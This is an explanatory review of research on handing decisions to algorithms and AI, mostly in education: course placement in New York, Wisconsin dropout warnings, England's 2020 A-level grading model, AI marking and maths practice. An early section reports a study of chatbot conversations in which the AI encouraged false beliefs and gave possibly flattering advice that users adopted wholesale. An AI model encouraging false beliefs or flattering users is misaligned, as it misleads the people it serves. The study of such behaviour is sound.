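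*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) describes a survey in which developers who found supervising a coding agent more demanding were more likely to agree that they approved code they did not fully understand. Asked what would make them grant an agent more autonomy, about two thirds of those who answered mentioned reliability. Fifty-nine per cent wanted to be able to limit the agent, see what it was doing or undo its actions, so better results alone would apparently not satisfy many of them.

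### Conversations in which people cede judgement

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked at decisions that, unlike code, can't be tested by running them. The team, some of them at Anthropic, had Claude rate 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. One measure was whether users handed over moral judgements, another was whether they handed over actions that ought to express their own values, and a third covered false beliefs that the AI encouraged.

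Severe cases of each kind appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and under 1 per cent of those on software. In one pattern, users repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic interest and apparently sent the AI's messages word for word. User-rated conversations contained more such cases in late 2025 than a year earlier. Sharma and colleagues warn that the rise may reflect a change in who leaves ratings.

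Delegation looks far more common in another set of records. Anthropic let three outside research groups study its data using their own questions, without giving them the conversations. A Stanford group found that in over half of conversations from April and May 2026, people delegated tasks that affected others or were hard to undo. But in nearly three quarters, people set the direction and the AI assisted. The two studies measure different things, since someone who asks for a draft of a legal letter and then rewrites it has delegated a consequential task but still used their own judgement.

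The records can't show whether the AI decided better than these users would have, because nobody knows what the users would have written or done alone. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that Sharma and colleagues rated as moderate or severe. They may have done so because the advice was good, because it was flattering, or because it is pleasant to have a hard decision taken away. They also gave these ratings too early to know how the advice would turn out. Some users returned after sending a message the AI had drafted and said that it hadn't sounded like them, but most people who regret a message have no reason to go back and tell the chatbot.

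## Machine decisions in use in schools and colleges

Schools and colleges have used machines' outputs to place students in courses, warn that a student may drop out, award grades when exams were impossible, and mark work. These institutions track who passes and who graduates, so researchers can sometimes find out whether an output led to a better result, whereas chatbot records rarely show how a decision turned out.

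### Course placement in New York

Bergman, Kopko and Rodríguez (2024), in *A Seven-College Experiment Using Algorithms to Track Students*, tested a placement program much like the one in the college example. Their trial covered 12,526 first-year students at seven community colleges in New York State. These colleges admit anyone who has finished high school, then start each student in a college-level course or a remedial one. Remedial courses cost tuition but earn no credit towards a degree.

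The colleges already placed students by their scores on a computerised test, usually ACCUPLACER, and sent those below a cut-off to remedial courses. At least 71 per cent of American colleges use test scores to place students. Because the trial compared one mechanical rule with another, it doesn't show whether a program places students better than a good adviser would.

The new rule estimated each student's chance of getting a C or better in the college-level course. The researchers fitted a separate formula for each college and subject, using earlier students' records. The main inputs were test scores and high school grades. Some colleges added the years since high school, the type of diploma, class rank or other exam results. The formulas were simple weighted sums, like many in Meehl's review, partly because the colleges' testing software couldn't run anything more complicated.

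Predictions based on both test scores and high school grades were better than those based on test scores alone, but not very accurate. Test scores explained about 10 per cent of the variation in who passed maths and less than 1 per cent in English. Adding high school grades typically explained another 10 per cent in both subjects.

Teaching staff chose the cut-offs. The researchers gave each department a spreadsheet that showed how many students would enter the college-level course at every possible cut-off, and how many of those would probably pass. In the paper's invented example, the test puts 40 per cent of students in college-level English, and 60 per cent of them pass. With the algorithm and a cut-off of 45 per cent, the college could put 75 per cent of students there and still expect 60 per cent to pass. By the earlier formula, p > F / (F + R), choosing that cut-off means treating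 a failed course as about four fifths as bad as a needless remedial term. The departments probably didn't think of it that way, and generally picked cut-offs that would keep pass rates where they were.

The staff therefore controlled the rule, while the software placed each student as soon as the student finished the test. The software also assigned students at random to the old rule or the new one, and neither the students nor their instructors knew which rule was used.

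Of every 100 students, the algorithm moved about 49 up to a higher English course and 6 down to a lower one. In maths it moved 15 up and 8 down. In the first term, students in the algorithm group were 14 percentage points more likely to take college-level English and 7 points more likely to pass it. The gains in maths were only 2.6 and 1.9 points, perhaps because students could put off maths until later. On average, the algorithm group attempted 1.1 fewer remedial credits and earned about half a credit more towards a degree. They passed 63 per cent of the college credits they attempted, compared with 64 per cent in the other group.

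The best evidence that the algorithm chose better comes from students on whom the two rules disagreed. Students whom only the algorithm would have put in the college-level course passed more often than students whom only the test would have put there, by 10 percentage points in maths and 12 in English. The What Works Clearinghouse's *Who Should Take College-Level Courses?* (2021), a US government review of an earlier report on the trial, found that the trial met the reviewers' standards without reservations.

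### Who gained from the placement algorithm

The algorithm did not use race, sex or income. It raised the share of students placed in college-level courses in almost every group that Bergman and colleagues examined, although not clearly for men in maths. In English, the share rose more for Black students than for White students. In maths, it rose more for women than for men, but less for Hispanic students than for White students. Pass rates stayed about the same in every group.

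Comparing placement rates alone can't show whether a rule is unfair, since one group might be better prepared than another. The researchers looked at one college where nearly every student would have entered the college-level course under at least one of the two rules. Because the rule was assigned at random, they could estimate how students of every kind would do in that course. This largely avoided the problem of unseen outcomes that affects studies of judges. Under the test, Black students were about 15 percentage points less likely to enter college-level maths than White students with the same result in the course. Under the algorithm, the gap was about 6 points. For Hispanic students it fell from 14 points to about 2, and for women compared with men from 13 to about 2.

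At the same college, a formula for English fitted only to students who had passed the placement test made nearly twice the prediction error of one fitted to a broader group. In maths, limiting the group this way made almost no difference. A college that builds a program from its own records can't know in advance how much the outcomes it hasn't seen will affect the program's accuracy.

### Predicting who will pass and who will benefit

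The gains shrank with time. Kopko, Daniels and Cullinan followed the students for nine terms, about four and a half years, in *The Long-Term Effectiveness of Multiple Measures Assessment* (2023). By the end, the algorithm group was only 2 percentage points more likely to have passed college-level English, and no more likely to have passed college-level maths. In both groups, 21 per cent had earned a credential such as a degree or certificate. The algorithm hadn't measurably narrowed the gaps in course completion between racial groups, between men and women, or between richer and poorer students.

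These averages include many students whom both rules would have placed in the same course. The results are more striking for those whose course depended on the rule:

| Students whom the algorithm would move | Took the college-level course, test group | Took the college-level course, algorithm group | Change in share who passed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up in maths | 54% | 69% | +8 points |
| Up in English | 64% | 78% | +7 points |
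| Down in maths | 78% | 62% | −5 points |
| Down in English | 83% | 71% | −7 points |

The students in the last two rows had test scores high enough for the college-level course, but the algorithm gave them a poor chance of passing. They were less likely ever to pass it if the college acted on that prediction. Many of those the college sent to remedial courses never reached the college-level course.

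The prediction could be accurate and the placement still be wrong, because the algorithm estimated only how a student would do in the college-level course. To choose between the courses, a college also needs to know how she would do if she took the remedial course first:

benefit of direct entry = P(eventually passes | college-level course) − P(eventually passes | remedial course first).

Suppose one student has a 40 per cent chance of passing if she goes straight in and a 30 per cent chance if she starts with the remedial course. A cut-off of 45 per cent sends her to the remedial course, which lowers her chances. Another student might have a 70 per cent chance if he goes straight in and a 75 per cent chance if he starts with the remedial course. The same cut-off sends him straight in, although he is one of the few students the remedial course would help.

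Bergman and colleagues used data on students whom the two rules would have placed differently to estimate who benefits from remedial courses, measured by total credits earned. They estimated that only about 10 per cent of students gained from remedial maths and 6 per cent from remedial English. An algorithm that placed students by expected benefit would have changed 63 per cent of the maths placements made by the algorithm that predicted who would pass. These estimates are less certain than the trial's main results because they rely on a statistical model to find patterns among individual students. But they agree with the table, and together the estimates and the table suggest that the algorithm in the trial helped mainly by letting more students skip remedial courses.

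Without an algorithm, a college could still have let more students skip remedial classes by lowering the cut-off on the placement test. It would probably have had to accept more failures in the college-level course, because the test was worse than the algorithm at predicting who would pass. The algorithm let departments open the course to more students without accepting more failures.

Colleges had little financial reason to adopt the algorithm. Kopko and colleagues calculated that it cost $70 more per student to run than the test but saved $140 per student overall, because students took fewer remedial courses. The savings went to students and the public, and colleges probably wouldn't recover their costs. The argument's third premise, that those who delegate gain an advantage, therefore doesn't fit this case well.

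### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

People made the decisions under Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS). From 2012 the state's Department of Public Instruction used more than 40 facts about each middle school student, including test scores, family income and race, to estimate the student's chance of graduating from high school on time. The system labelled about 11 per cent of students high risk and 6 per cent moderate risk. School counsellors could look up the scores when deciding which new students to help first. The department recommended starting with the high-risk group, but nobody had to use the scores.

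The system ranked students well. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, compared the scores of about 215,000 students with their later results. Nearly 97 per cent of the students rated low-risk graduated on time, as did 83 per cent of those rated moderate-risk and fewer than 70 per cent of those rated high-risk. In about 80 per cent of pairs of one student who graduated on time and one who didn't, the system gave the better score to the student who graduated on time.

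To find out whether the warnings helped anyone, the researchers compared students on either side of the cut-off for the high-risk label. A student was labelled high risk if her estimated chance of graduating, plus a margin of about 0.03, was below 0.785. Students just above and just below that line were almost identical except for the label, so if the label led schools to give effective help, those just below it should have graduated more often.

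The high-risk label raised the graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 11.6, so the data are also consistent with no effect. An effect of 5 points would be large, about the difference between an ordinary school and a very good one in Wisconsin. The method measures only the label's effect on students near the cutoff for the label, so it could miss an effect of the system as a whole if counsellors ignored the labels and worked down the list of scores.

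One reason an accurate warning might not help is that it comes without advice on what to do. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that schools received no prescriptive guidance on how to act on the scores, and that nobody systematically recorded what help students received. A counsellor who already knew a student was failing and often absent may have learned little from a red label beside the student's name.

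Another reason is that the extra accuracy may not have changed how many students the help would rescue. Perdomo and colleagues built a second predictor that used only facts about schools and districts, such as size, spending and average test scores, so it gave the same score to everyone in the same surroundings. Of the 11 per cent of students it rated most at risk, 68 per cent graduated on time. The figure was 61 per cent for the 11 per cent rated most at risk by a predictor with individual data.

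The individual predictor was more accurate, but using it might not produce more graduates. Suppose that help raises a student's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, unless the student is already almost certain to graduate. Wisconsin has about 65,000 students in each year group. Helping 11 per cent of them, or about 7,150 students, would then produce about 360 more graduates, whichever predictor chose them.

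This result assumes that help works equally well in both groups. Suppose instead that it works for one in eight of the students who would otherwise fail to graduate on time. The individual predictor finds more of those students, so helping the people on its list would produce about 350 more graduates, compared with about 290 for the school-based list. Perdomo and colleagues see no reason to expect such a difference. They note that students on the school-based list had better attendance and test scores, so they might respond better to help. Nobody knows which assumption is right, because the state didn't record what schools did with the warnings.

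The school-based approach overlooks struggling students in successful schools. But it can direct help that individual scores cannot, such as smaller classes or better buildings. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools accounted for 10 per cent of the students who left without a diploma. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that school-level predictions were equally reliable and offered "a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes".

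Evidence from elsewhere is somewhat more favourable to early warning systems. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) cites experimental evidence that the systems can reduce chronic absence and course failure. Perdomo and colleagues say the same trial, which covered 73 schools in three Midwestern states, found a small fall in chronic absence and no effect on the other outcomes measured. The trial lasted only a year, which was too short to show whether more students graduated.

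### The people behind the scores

Many students didn't know that DEWS existed. In The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), Black students from Wisconsin said they were shocked to learn about it in their junior year. They thought it was wrong for their skin colour to affect whether the state labelled them high risk, especially when the predictions were often mistaken.

The researchers found a different racial problem. Among students whose real chance of graduating was 80 per cent, White students had scores of around 0.35 and non-White students around 0.6, where a lower score means a higher predicted risk. A school that worked down the list would therefore have helped White students before equally at-risk students of other races. Whether this error hurt non-White students depends on what each school did with the scores. It deprived them of help if a high-risk label brought tutoring,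 but spared some of them a stigma if the label mostly made teachers expect less.

Wisconsin DPI withdrew the scores on 12 October 2023, about three weeks after The Markup's article. In a letter, it told school districts to use local data instead, and called the withdrawal a pause to explore tools that would meet the current needs of staff and students. On-time graduation reached a record 92 per cent in the 2024–25 school year, according to Wisconsin DPI's *New, certified student data available on DPI's WISEdash Public Portal*. Graduation did not obviously collapse without the scores, but this doesn't show that they were useless, because graduation depends on many other things.

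The Wisconsin case shows how a machine can predict well without improving the decision. The system predicted which students were likely to drop out, but counsellors needed to know whom they could help, and how.

### A-level grades without exams

In 2020, a machine decided grades in England for A-levels, the subject exams that most university applicants take at about 18. On 18 March the government cancelled that summer's exams because of the pandemic. The exam regulator, Ofqual, explained in its interim report, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), that students would instead receive the grade they would most likely have got.

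Schools sent the exam boards a grade for each student and a ranking of the students in each subject. Teachers' grades were generally higher than earlier exam results, and some schools were more generous than others, so Ofqual designed a statistical model to standardise the grades. For most classes, the model started from the grades the school's students had achieved in that subject over the previous three years. It adjusted them if that year's students had done better or worse than earlier ones in their exams at 16, then assigned the resulting grades in the order of the teachers' ranking. Teachers' grades counted fully only in very small classes and partly in slightly larger ones.

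Suppose a school has 20 chemistry students whose earlier results were similar to those of previous classes. Over the past three years, none of the school's chemistry students got an A*, the top grade, while 10 per cent got an A and 30 per cent a B. This year's class therefore gets no A*, two As and six Bs. The teachers had given their best student an A* and the next four an A.

| Place in the ranking | Teachers' grade | Model's grade |
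|---|---|---|
| 1 | A* | A |
| 2 | A | A |
| 3 | A | B |
| 4 | A | B |
| 5 | A | B |

The best student can't get an A*, however well she would have done in the exam. Her own exam results at 16 affect her grade only by slightly shifting the class average.

A model like this can be the most accurate one available and still give her a lower grade than she would have earned. Suppose there are 1,000 such classes, and each has a one in ten chance of containing a student who would have earned an A*. The best guess for any one class is that it has none. That guess would be correct for about 900 classes and wrong for about 100, so about 100 students would miss out on an A* they would have earned. The model can't identify them without more information about individual students, although their teachers might be able to.

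In emails from 2020, one correspondent warned that students would be judged on their school's record instead of their own merit. The correspondent also expected the model to penalise improving schools, and asked what would protect poorer and ethnic minority students. The government later released the emails, which are collected in Schools Week's *John Dickens* (2021).

Whether the model graded better than the teachers depends on the measure. It kept national results much closer to those of earlier years than the teachers' grades did, which mattered to Ofqual because employers and universities compare students from different years. *Letter to heads of centre* (2020) promised schools that the grades would carry "the same currency" as any others. Nobody can say how often the model gave an individual student the right grade, because the students never sat the exams.

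Students had little power to change the outcome. Exam boards fixed the adjustments for each subject and school, and the full details of the model appeared only on results day, 13 August. A student couldn't appeal against her teachers' grade or her place in their ranking. Her school could appeal for her, but mainly on the ground that the exam board had used the wrong data. It couldn't simply argue that she was better than its past students.

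The model lowered about 39 per cent of the A-level grades teachers submitted. After days of protest, the government and Ofqual abandoned it on 17 August, and Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, admitted that it had damaged public confidence. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) records that each student received the higher of the teachers' grade and the model's.

That rule overrode nearly every grade the model had lowered, without any check on which of them were wrong. It helped the student who deserved her A*, along with everyone whose teachers had been too generous. It harmed less visible people, such as applicants from other years who had to compete against higher grades.

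### Marking with AI

Teachers can start marking with AI without a public body deciding that they should, because they can paste an essay into a chatbot. In August 2025 Anthropic published a report on how educators use Claude. Axios' *Educators are turning to AI, even for grading* (2025) explains that the company analysed 74,000 anonymised conversations from May and June that appeared to come from people working in higher education. Anthropic separated automation, in which a user hands over a whole task, from augmentation, in which the user and the AI work on it together.

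Grading was one of educators' less common uses of Claude, but Anthropic classified 48.9 per cent of that use as heavily automated. The educators the company surveyed rated grading as the task at which AI was least effective. Kelly (2025), in *Top 3 Faculty Uses of Gen AI*, quotes the company as calling this a "disconnect" between what educators attempt and what they consider appropriate.

The two findings can both be true without anyone acting against their beliefs. Suppose 90 of 100 lecturers think AI marks badly and never use it for marking. The other ten think it marks well enough and use it, and five of them let it do the whole job. Half of the lecturers who mark with AI would then be automating the task, while nine in ten of all lecturers disapprove. To show that educators do what they say they oppose, researchers would have to compare each educator's stated views with how that educator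 uses AI. The Greek grading experiment came closer to this, since teachers who were wary of AI grading still corrected an AI's harsh mark less fully than a colleague's.

The 48.9 per cent figure is also weaker evidence of delegation than it seems. In Kelly's summary, it covers a category that includes keeping student records as well as evaluating performance. When Claude marks an essay from start to finish, the conversation doesn't show whether the lecturer then rereads the essay or copies the mark straight into the gradebook, and only copying the mark is delegation in the sense used here. The conversations also contain no independently established marks, so they can't show whether Claude marked better or worse than the lecturers would have.

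States delegate the marking of their tests more openly. In December 2023 Texas began to use a computer program to score most of the written answers in its state tests, a job it had previously given to thousands of temporary human scorers. The state planned for people to rescore about a quarter of the answers, including those that were hard for the program to score. This resembles the arrangement that worked best in the experiments with photographs, in which the machine passed its uncertain cases to people. But such programs learn from human scores, and agreement with human scorers is the usual test of their quality. A program can pass that test by being as good as the scorers or by copying their mistakes, such as rewarding an essay for its length.

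An ordinary teacher has no comparable system for deciding which marks to check. She can override any mark, but she doesn't have to check it first. Companies are also making it easier not to check. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Launches Free 'Claude for Teachers' to Help US Educators*, teachers can set Claude a recurring task of reviewing "exit tickets", the short answers that pupils hand in at the end of a lesson, and preparing the next day's lesson plan. Mistakes in judging exit tickets do little harm because the teacher sees the class again the next day, but they are harder to correct on a final essay.

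### What people accepted and what they rejected

Accuracy doesn't explain which of these systems survived. Wisconsin withdrew a system that ranked students well, while some educators delegate marking to an AI even though their colleagues think marking is what it does worst. People also didn't always reject systems that gave them no say. The New York algorithm decided placements without asking the students, and colleges elsewhere have been adopting similar methods.

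The placement algorithm and the A-level model make the most useful comparison because both used past results to make decisions about individuals. The placement algorithm mostly moved students up, while the A-level model mostly moved them down. Staff at each college chose the placement cut-offs, but schools had no say over the A-level adjustments. A student in a remedial course could still take the college-level course later, whereas a student who missed her A-level grades could lose a university place within days. Any of these differences might explain why only the A-level model provoked protests, but with so few cases we can't tell which mattered most.

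People also need to know about a decision before they can object to it. In England, teachers could see on results day which of their grades the model had lowered. In Wisconsin, students objected once they found out about the scores. In New York, the students the algorithm moved down didn't know that the old test would have let them into the college-level course. Four years later, they were less likely to have passed it.

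## Which educational decisions to hand over

A good result meant something different for the placement algorithm, the dropout scores and the A-level model. A school has to know what would make a decision good before it can judge whether a machine decides better. Educational decisions fall roughly into four kinds, according to what makes them good.

| Kind of decision | Example | What makes it good |
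|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Will this student pass the course? | It matches what happens later |
| Judgement against a rubric | Does this lab report explain its errors? | It matches what careful markers would agree on |
| Choice between aims | Should pupils have more music or more mathematics? | It serves aims that the people affected have reason to accept |
| Choice made in order to learn | Which method should the student try first? | The student decides better next time |

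Many decisions mix these kinds. When a head teacher considers suspending a pupil for fighting, whether the pupil broke the rules is a judgement against a rubric, and whether he will fight again is a forecast. How to weigh his education against his classmates' safety is a choice between aims. A school could use a machine for the first two questions and leave the third to people.

### Forecasts and marks

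Meehl's argument for delegating forecasts is that it is wrong to use the less accurate method, and the New York placement trial supports it. The college can also compare a program's forecasts with the results and correct them. A program can forecast the wrong thing accurately, as the New York algorithm did when it predicted who would pass instead of who would benefit. That is a reason to change what the program forecasts, not to rely on an adviser's less accurate forecast.

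Marking is less clear-cut. A machine can apply the same standard to the first essay and the hundredth, and the tutors Chen and colleagues studied would have been more accurate if they had copied the AI. But accuracy is usually measured by agreement with careful markers, so a machine that scores well can't show that their shared view was wrong.

A machine may also mark some lines of a rubric well and others poorly. *AI-Assisted Assessment of Experimental Physics Laboratory Reports* (2026) found that the reliability of AI feedback depended on the type of evidence, and recommended using AI to show teachers where a report needs their attention. A school could go further and let the AI mark the lines on which it agrees with careful markers as often as they agree with each other. But marking reports also shows a teacher what her class has misunderstood, and she would lose some of that information.

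### Choices between contested aims

People often make these choices badly. Two head teachers may punish the same offence differently, and a curriculum may reflect whichever parents complain loudest. A machine could apply an agreed policy consistently. It might also predict better than a head teacher what parents, pupils and teachers would accept after a proper discussion.

Accuracy still can't settle which aim matters more. Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, gives the example of a school that could aim for test scores, curiosity, inclusion, mastery of a subject or preparation for citizenship. Predicting what people would accept doesn't avoid the problem, since someone must still decide whose views count. Parents who argued against a policy and lost also have a reason to accept it that they wouldn't have if a machine had only predicted that they would lose.

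Teachers seem to want to keep setting the goals. *Practitioner Voices Summit* (2026) reports that when a group of teachers drew up criteria for judging AI tools, the vast majority of the criteria were for an assistant that carries out teachers' goals. Only 3 per cent were for a coach that could improve their teaching. But parents and pupils also have a claim to set the goals.

### Choices that students make in order to learn

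A student with a word problem has to decide what to calculate, and the exercise is meant to help her decide better next time. If a chatbot decides for her, the answer is more likely to be right, but the teacher already has the answer, and the student misses the practice.

Let Q be the value of getting a better answer today, and L the value of the learning she loses by not working it out. Delegation is worthwhile only if

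Q > L.

In a practice exercise, Q is close to zero, so delegation does more harm than good if it reduces learning even slightly, however accurate the machine is. At work, Q can be very large. A trainee nurse calculating a real patient's dose should use the most reliable method available and practise her own calculations on invented patients.

There is still a good case for delegating some of a student's choices. A dyslexic student in a history course can let software correct her spelling without learning any less history. A machine may also choose her next exercise better than she would. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* cites a meta-analysis in which tutoring systems that adapt to the student produced moderate to large gains if students engaged with the work themselves. But a student who never chooses what to study gets no practice in planning her studies, which matters more for an undergraduate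 than for a ten-year-old.

### What happened to mathematics practice

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* examined how students' practice changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It used records from ALEKS, an online mathematics program, including 3.2 million learning interactions between 2015 and 2025. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS.

They had no record of who used AI, so they compared two kinds of problem. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer within seconds. A graph problem requires her to read a plot and manipulate it on the screen, which is much harder to pass to a chatbot. If students had simply become quicker at mathematics, their times should have fallen for both kinds. The researchers therefore measured

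change in time on word problems − change in time on graph problems.

Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the differences were as follows:

| Students | Time on word problems, relative to graph problems |
|---|---|
| Grade 5 (about age ten) | No detectable change |
| Middle school | −9% |
| High school | −31% |
| College | −27% |

After the release, a word problem that would have taken a college student ten minutes took a little over seven. Before it, high school and college students had been getting slightly slower at word problems relative to graph problems, so the true change may be larger. The researchers suggest that older students work alone more often and have easier access to AI, though they didn't measure either.

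Many American colleges use a version of ALEKS as a placement test, which some students take under supervision and others at home. Across 12.2 million answers, unsupervised students became about 12 per cent faster at word problems relative to graph problems, while supervised students showed no change. If students had found a quicker way to do word problems in their heads, they would have used it under supervision as well.

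To measure later knowledge, the researchers used a retest that students take after a chance to practise. One in every 30 questions is chosen regardless of how the student is doing, which avoids the bias of an adaptive test. In 6,698 supervised answers to these questions, the odds of getting a word problem right fell by 25 per cent relative to graph problems. That would lower a 60 per cent chance of a right answer to about 53 per cent. The confidence interval is wide, ranging from a 2 per cent fall in the odds to a 44 per cent fall. In unsupervised tests, the same odds rose by 85 per cent.

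The researchers argue that only AI use could explain why scores fell on supervised tests and rose on unsupervised ones. The rise is good evidence that students used AI during unsupervised tests, but weaker evidence that AI use during practice caused the fall, because the two changes could have separate causes. For example, the retest data begin in 2020, and pandemic schooling might have harmed students' work on word problems more than their work on graphs. The study also used different groups of students to measure practice and later knowledge, so it can't show that the students who rushed their practice were the ones who forgot.

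Randomised experiments fill part of this gap. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* summarises a trial by Bastani and colleagues in which about 1,000 high school students practised mathematics with or without unrestricted access to GPT-4. Access raised their practice scores by 48 per cent but lowered their scores by 17 per cent in a later exam taken without AI. In three experiments by Liu and colleagues, AI help also improved people's performance in mathematics and reading, but they gave up sooner and did worse when they later worked without it.

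When students have a chatbot answer for them, they also make colleges' forecasts about them less accurate. A placement program that relies on unsupervised test scores will overrate these students and may put them in courses they can't manage. This can happen even if the program places students better than any adviser when the scores are honest.

### When AI support helped

AI doesn't always harm learning. The supervised AI in the British tutoring trial may have slightly improved pupils' results on the next topic. It often answered a mistake with another question, so the pupil still had to find the answer, whereas a student using unrestricted GPT-4 could ask for the solution.

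That difference probably matters, but the two trials can't prove it. The British trial compared a supervised AI with a human tutor, while the high school trial compared AI with no AI, and the pupils and tests differed too.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) reports an experiment in which Gajos and Mamykina found that showing people an AI's explanation without its recommendation led to better decisions and to learning gains. People had to make the final decision themselves. A teacher choosing an AI tool should therefore ask which step the exercise teaches and whether the student still has to do it.

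### Capacity dissolution

Yao argues that learning would matter even if AI never made mistakes. He imagines an AI that carries out every task perfectly once people have set the goal, but has no authority to set goals itself. He worries about "capacity dissolution", in which people still get essays and decisions but lose the ability to explain, challenge or repair them. A small example is a student who submits a fluent essay but can't explain its main claim.

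This differs from ordinary loss of skill. Most people can no longer navigate by the stars, and that has few consequences. Yao wants people to keep five capacities: setting goals, giving reasons, contesting decisions, refusing or rebuilding a way of working, and taking part in practices where people learn judgement from each other. He doesn't think everyone needs to understand everything, as long as a student or patient can reach someone who understands the decision and has the power to change it.

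Yao calls this a normative argument, not a measurement of learning loss, but researchers could test some of its claims. One is that results can look better while ability declines. The ALEKS data fit that claim, since unsupervised scores on word problems rose while supervised scores fell. But those data measure mathematical skill, and Yao's concern is whether people can question and answer for what they delegate. He also expects the loss to build up, because each successful delegation removes another chance to practise. Researchers could test this by following new teachers who have always marked with AI and seeing whether they can defend a disputed mark, but Yao offers no such evidence.

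Other parts of Yao's argument depend on how he sets it up. He defines the perfect AI as having no authority over goals, so it follows almost automatically that people must still set them. Someone who would let a wise machine choose a school's aims will find little here to change their mind. The claim that a student should be able to defend her work is a view of what education is for. It is persuasive where a degree certifies that she understands something, but weaker where an employer only wants a program that runs. Yao accepts that judging the product alone can be enough in that case.

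He proposes assessing how students answer for their work, for example by asking them to justify their sources or respond to an objection they haven't seen before. This is sensible now that essays no longer prove much, but a ten-minute conversation with each of 150 students would take a lecturer 25 hours.

Yao also recognises that schools could use his argument to defend pointless routines, or to deny disabled students tools they need. He would keep a difficulty only if it gives people practice in a capacity that matters. This test is useful, but people will disagree about which capacities matter, so using it still requires a choice between aims.

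### Human agency and what students choose

In *Protecting and Promoting Human Agency in Education*, Viberg, Cukurova and colleagues (2026) report on a June 2025 workshop in Germany. They define agency as the capacity to act intentionally, make informed choices, exert meaningful control and influence events. They describe four ways to protect it. People can oversee AI, designers can make AI complement human abilities, and students and teachers can learn when to trust it. The fourth treats agency as arising between people, tools and institutions, so a school has to design its rules and routines as well as its software.

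The report draws on discussions and earlier research, not new data. Its claim that education should foster agency is a value judgement, which many people will share. Its warning that less agency may erode the skills people need for lifelong learning is an empirical claim, and the mathematics studies support part of it. They show that students can learn less when a machine does the work, but they didn't measure agency.

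Respecting a student's agency can also conflict with helping her learn. A student who knows that she will learn less if a chatbot does her homework, and uses it anyway to get to football practice, has made an informed choice. She might learn more mathematics in a supervised study hall, but she would lose that choice. A school may have to limit her choices at fifteen so that she has better ones at twenty-five, and the principle of respecting her current agency doesn't settle whether it should.

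Viberg and colleagues cite a study in which giving educators more agency in AI-based training most helped those who already wanted to improve. They also point out that delegation can increase agency. If an AI writes the feedback on an essay, even without a teacher checking it, the teacher can spend that time helping students use the feedback. Participants debated whether efficiency always reduces reflection, and the report does not settle which tasks people should delegate.

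### Evidence without a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) proposed a way to use a machine's knowledge without handing over the decision. Most decision aids recommend an answer and justify it. Miller's "evaluative AI" gives evidence for and against the options a person is considering, and usually recommends none of them. In his example, a tool for diagnosing skin lesions narrows seven possible conditions to three, and the doctor chooses which to explore. For one type of cancer, it lists the lesion's colour and bleeding as evidence for the diagnosis, and its itchiness and uneven shape as evidence against.

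Miller intended evaluative tools for decisions with fairly high stakes that people make rarely and have time to consider. Suppose a teacher is deciding whether to spend a week reteaching fractions before starting algebra. In a class test, 12 of her 30 pupils got the questions on adding fractions wrong. A conventional tool might recommend reteaching. With an evaluative tool, she first asks about one possible explanation, that the 12 pupils misunderstood the method, with the alternative being that they rushed.

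The tool finds that nine of the 12 made the same mistake, adding the top numbers and then the bottom ones. It also finds that most of them got similar questions right for homework. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, measure the strength of such evidence as

weight = log [P(evidence | explanation) / P(evidence | alternatives)].

Suppose the shared mistake is eight times as likely if the pupils misunderstood as if they rushed, and the correct homework is only a quarter as likely. With logarithms to base 2, the weights are +3 and −2, which add up to +1. If the two explanations seemed equally likely at first, misunderstanding is now twice as likely as rushing, a chance of about 67 per cent. (Adding the weights assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent.)

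The teacher knows that several of these pupils do their homework with a chatbot, information the tool lacks. She therefore ignores the homework, and the chance of a misunderstanding rises to 89 per cent. A bare recommendation would have given her no way to make this correction. But the freedom to ignore evidence would also let her dismiss good evidence that she found inconvenient.

She still has to decide what to do. Reteaching the whole class would take a week from the other 18 pupils, and taking the 12 aside would make them miss something else. The tool can estimate how much each group would gain or lose, but not how much each group's progress should count. Miller accepts that evaluative AI doesn't help to work out what matters to the people affected.

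### Whether evaluative AI works

Tests of the idea have had mixed results. Le and colleagues asked 302 people online to judge whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. By design, the model was wrong about half of the houses.

| What people saw | Agreed with the model when it was wrong | Disagreed when it was right | Forecast error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its prediction and the evidence for it | 74% | 18% | 0.29 |
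| Only the evidence for its prediction | 54% | 41% | 0.30 |
| Evidence for and against every price | 53% | 24% | 0.27 |

People who saw evidence about every option made the best forecasts and took no longer. But a model that is wrong half the time gives a big advantage to any method that makes people less likely to follow it. Compared with the recommendation, the evaluative version reduced over-reliance by about 21 percentage points and increased under-reliance by about 7. If those rates stayed the same for a model that was right a share m of the time, the evaluative version would produce more correct answers only if

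0.21(1 − m) > 0.07m,

which means that m must be below about 76 per cent, using the unrounded figures. The limit is lower still if some people who rejected a wrong prediction then chose another wrong price. People might respond differently to a better model, but this experiment gives little reason to withhold the recommendations of a very accurate one.

Kornowicz found no benefit from having AI offer people evidence for and against. He asked 375 people to estimate the chance that each of four strangers earned more than the median income. Those who could open the evidence had the largest average error, though the differences between groups could have been chance. They took about ten seconds longer per estimate than people without AI, and only 63 per cent of them opened both sides every time. People may like the idea of weighing evidence more than they like doing it. When Miller once described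 the two kinds of adviser to an audience of more than 100 people, all but three preferred the one who gives evidence instead of a recommendation.

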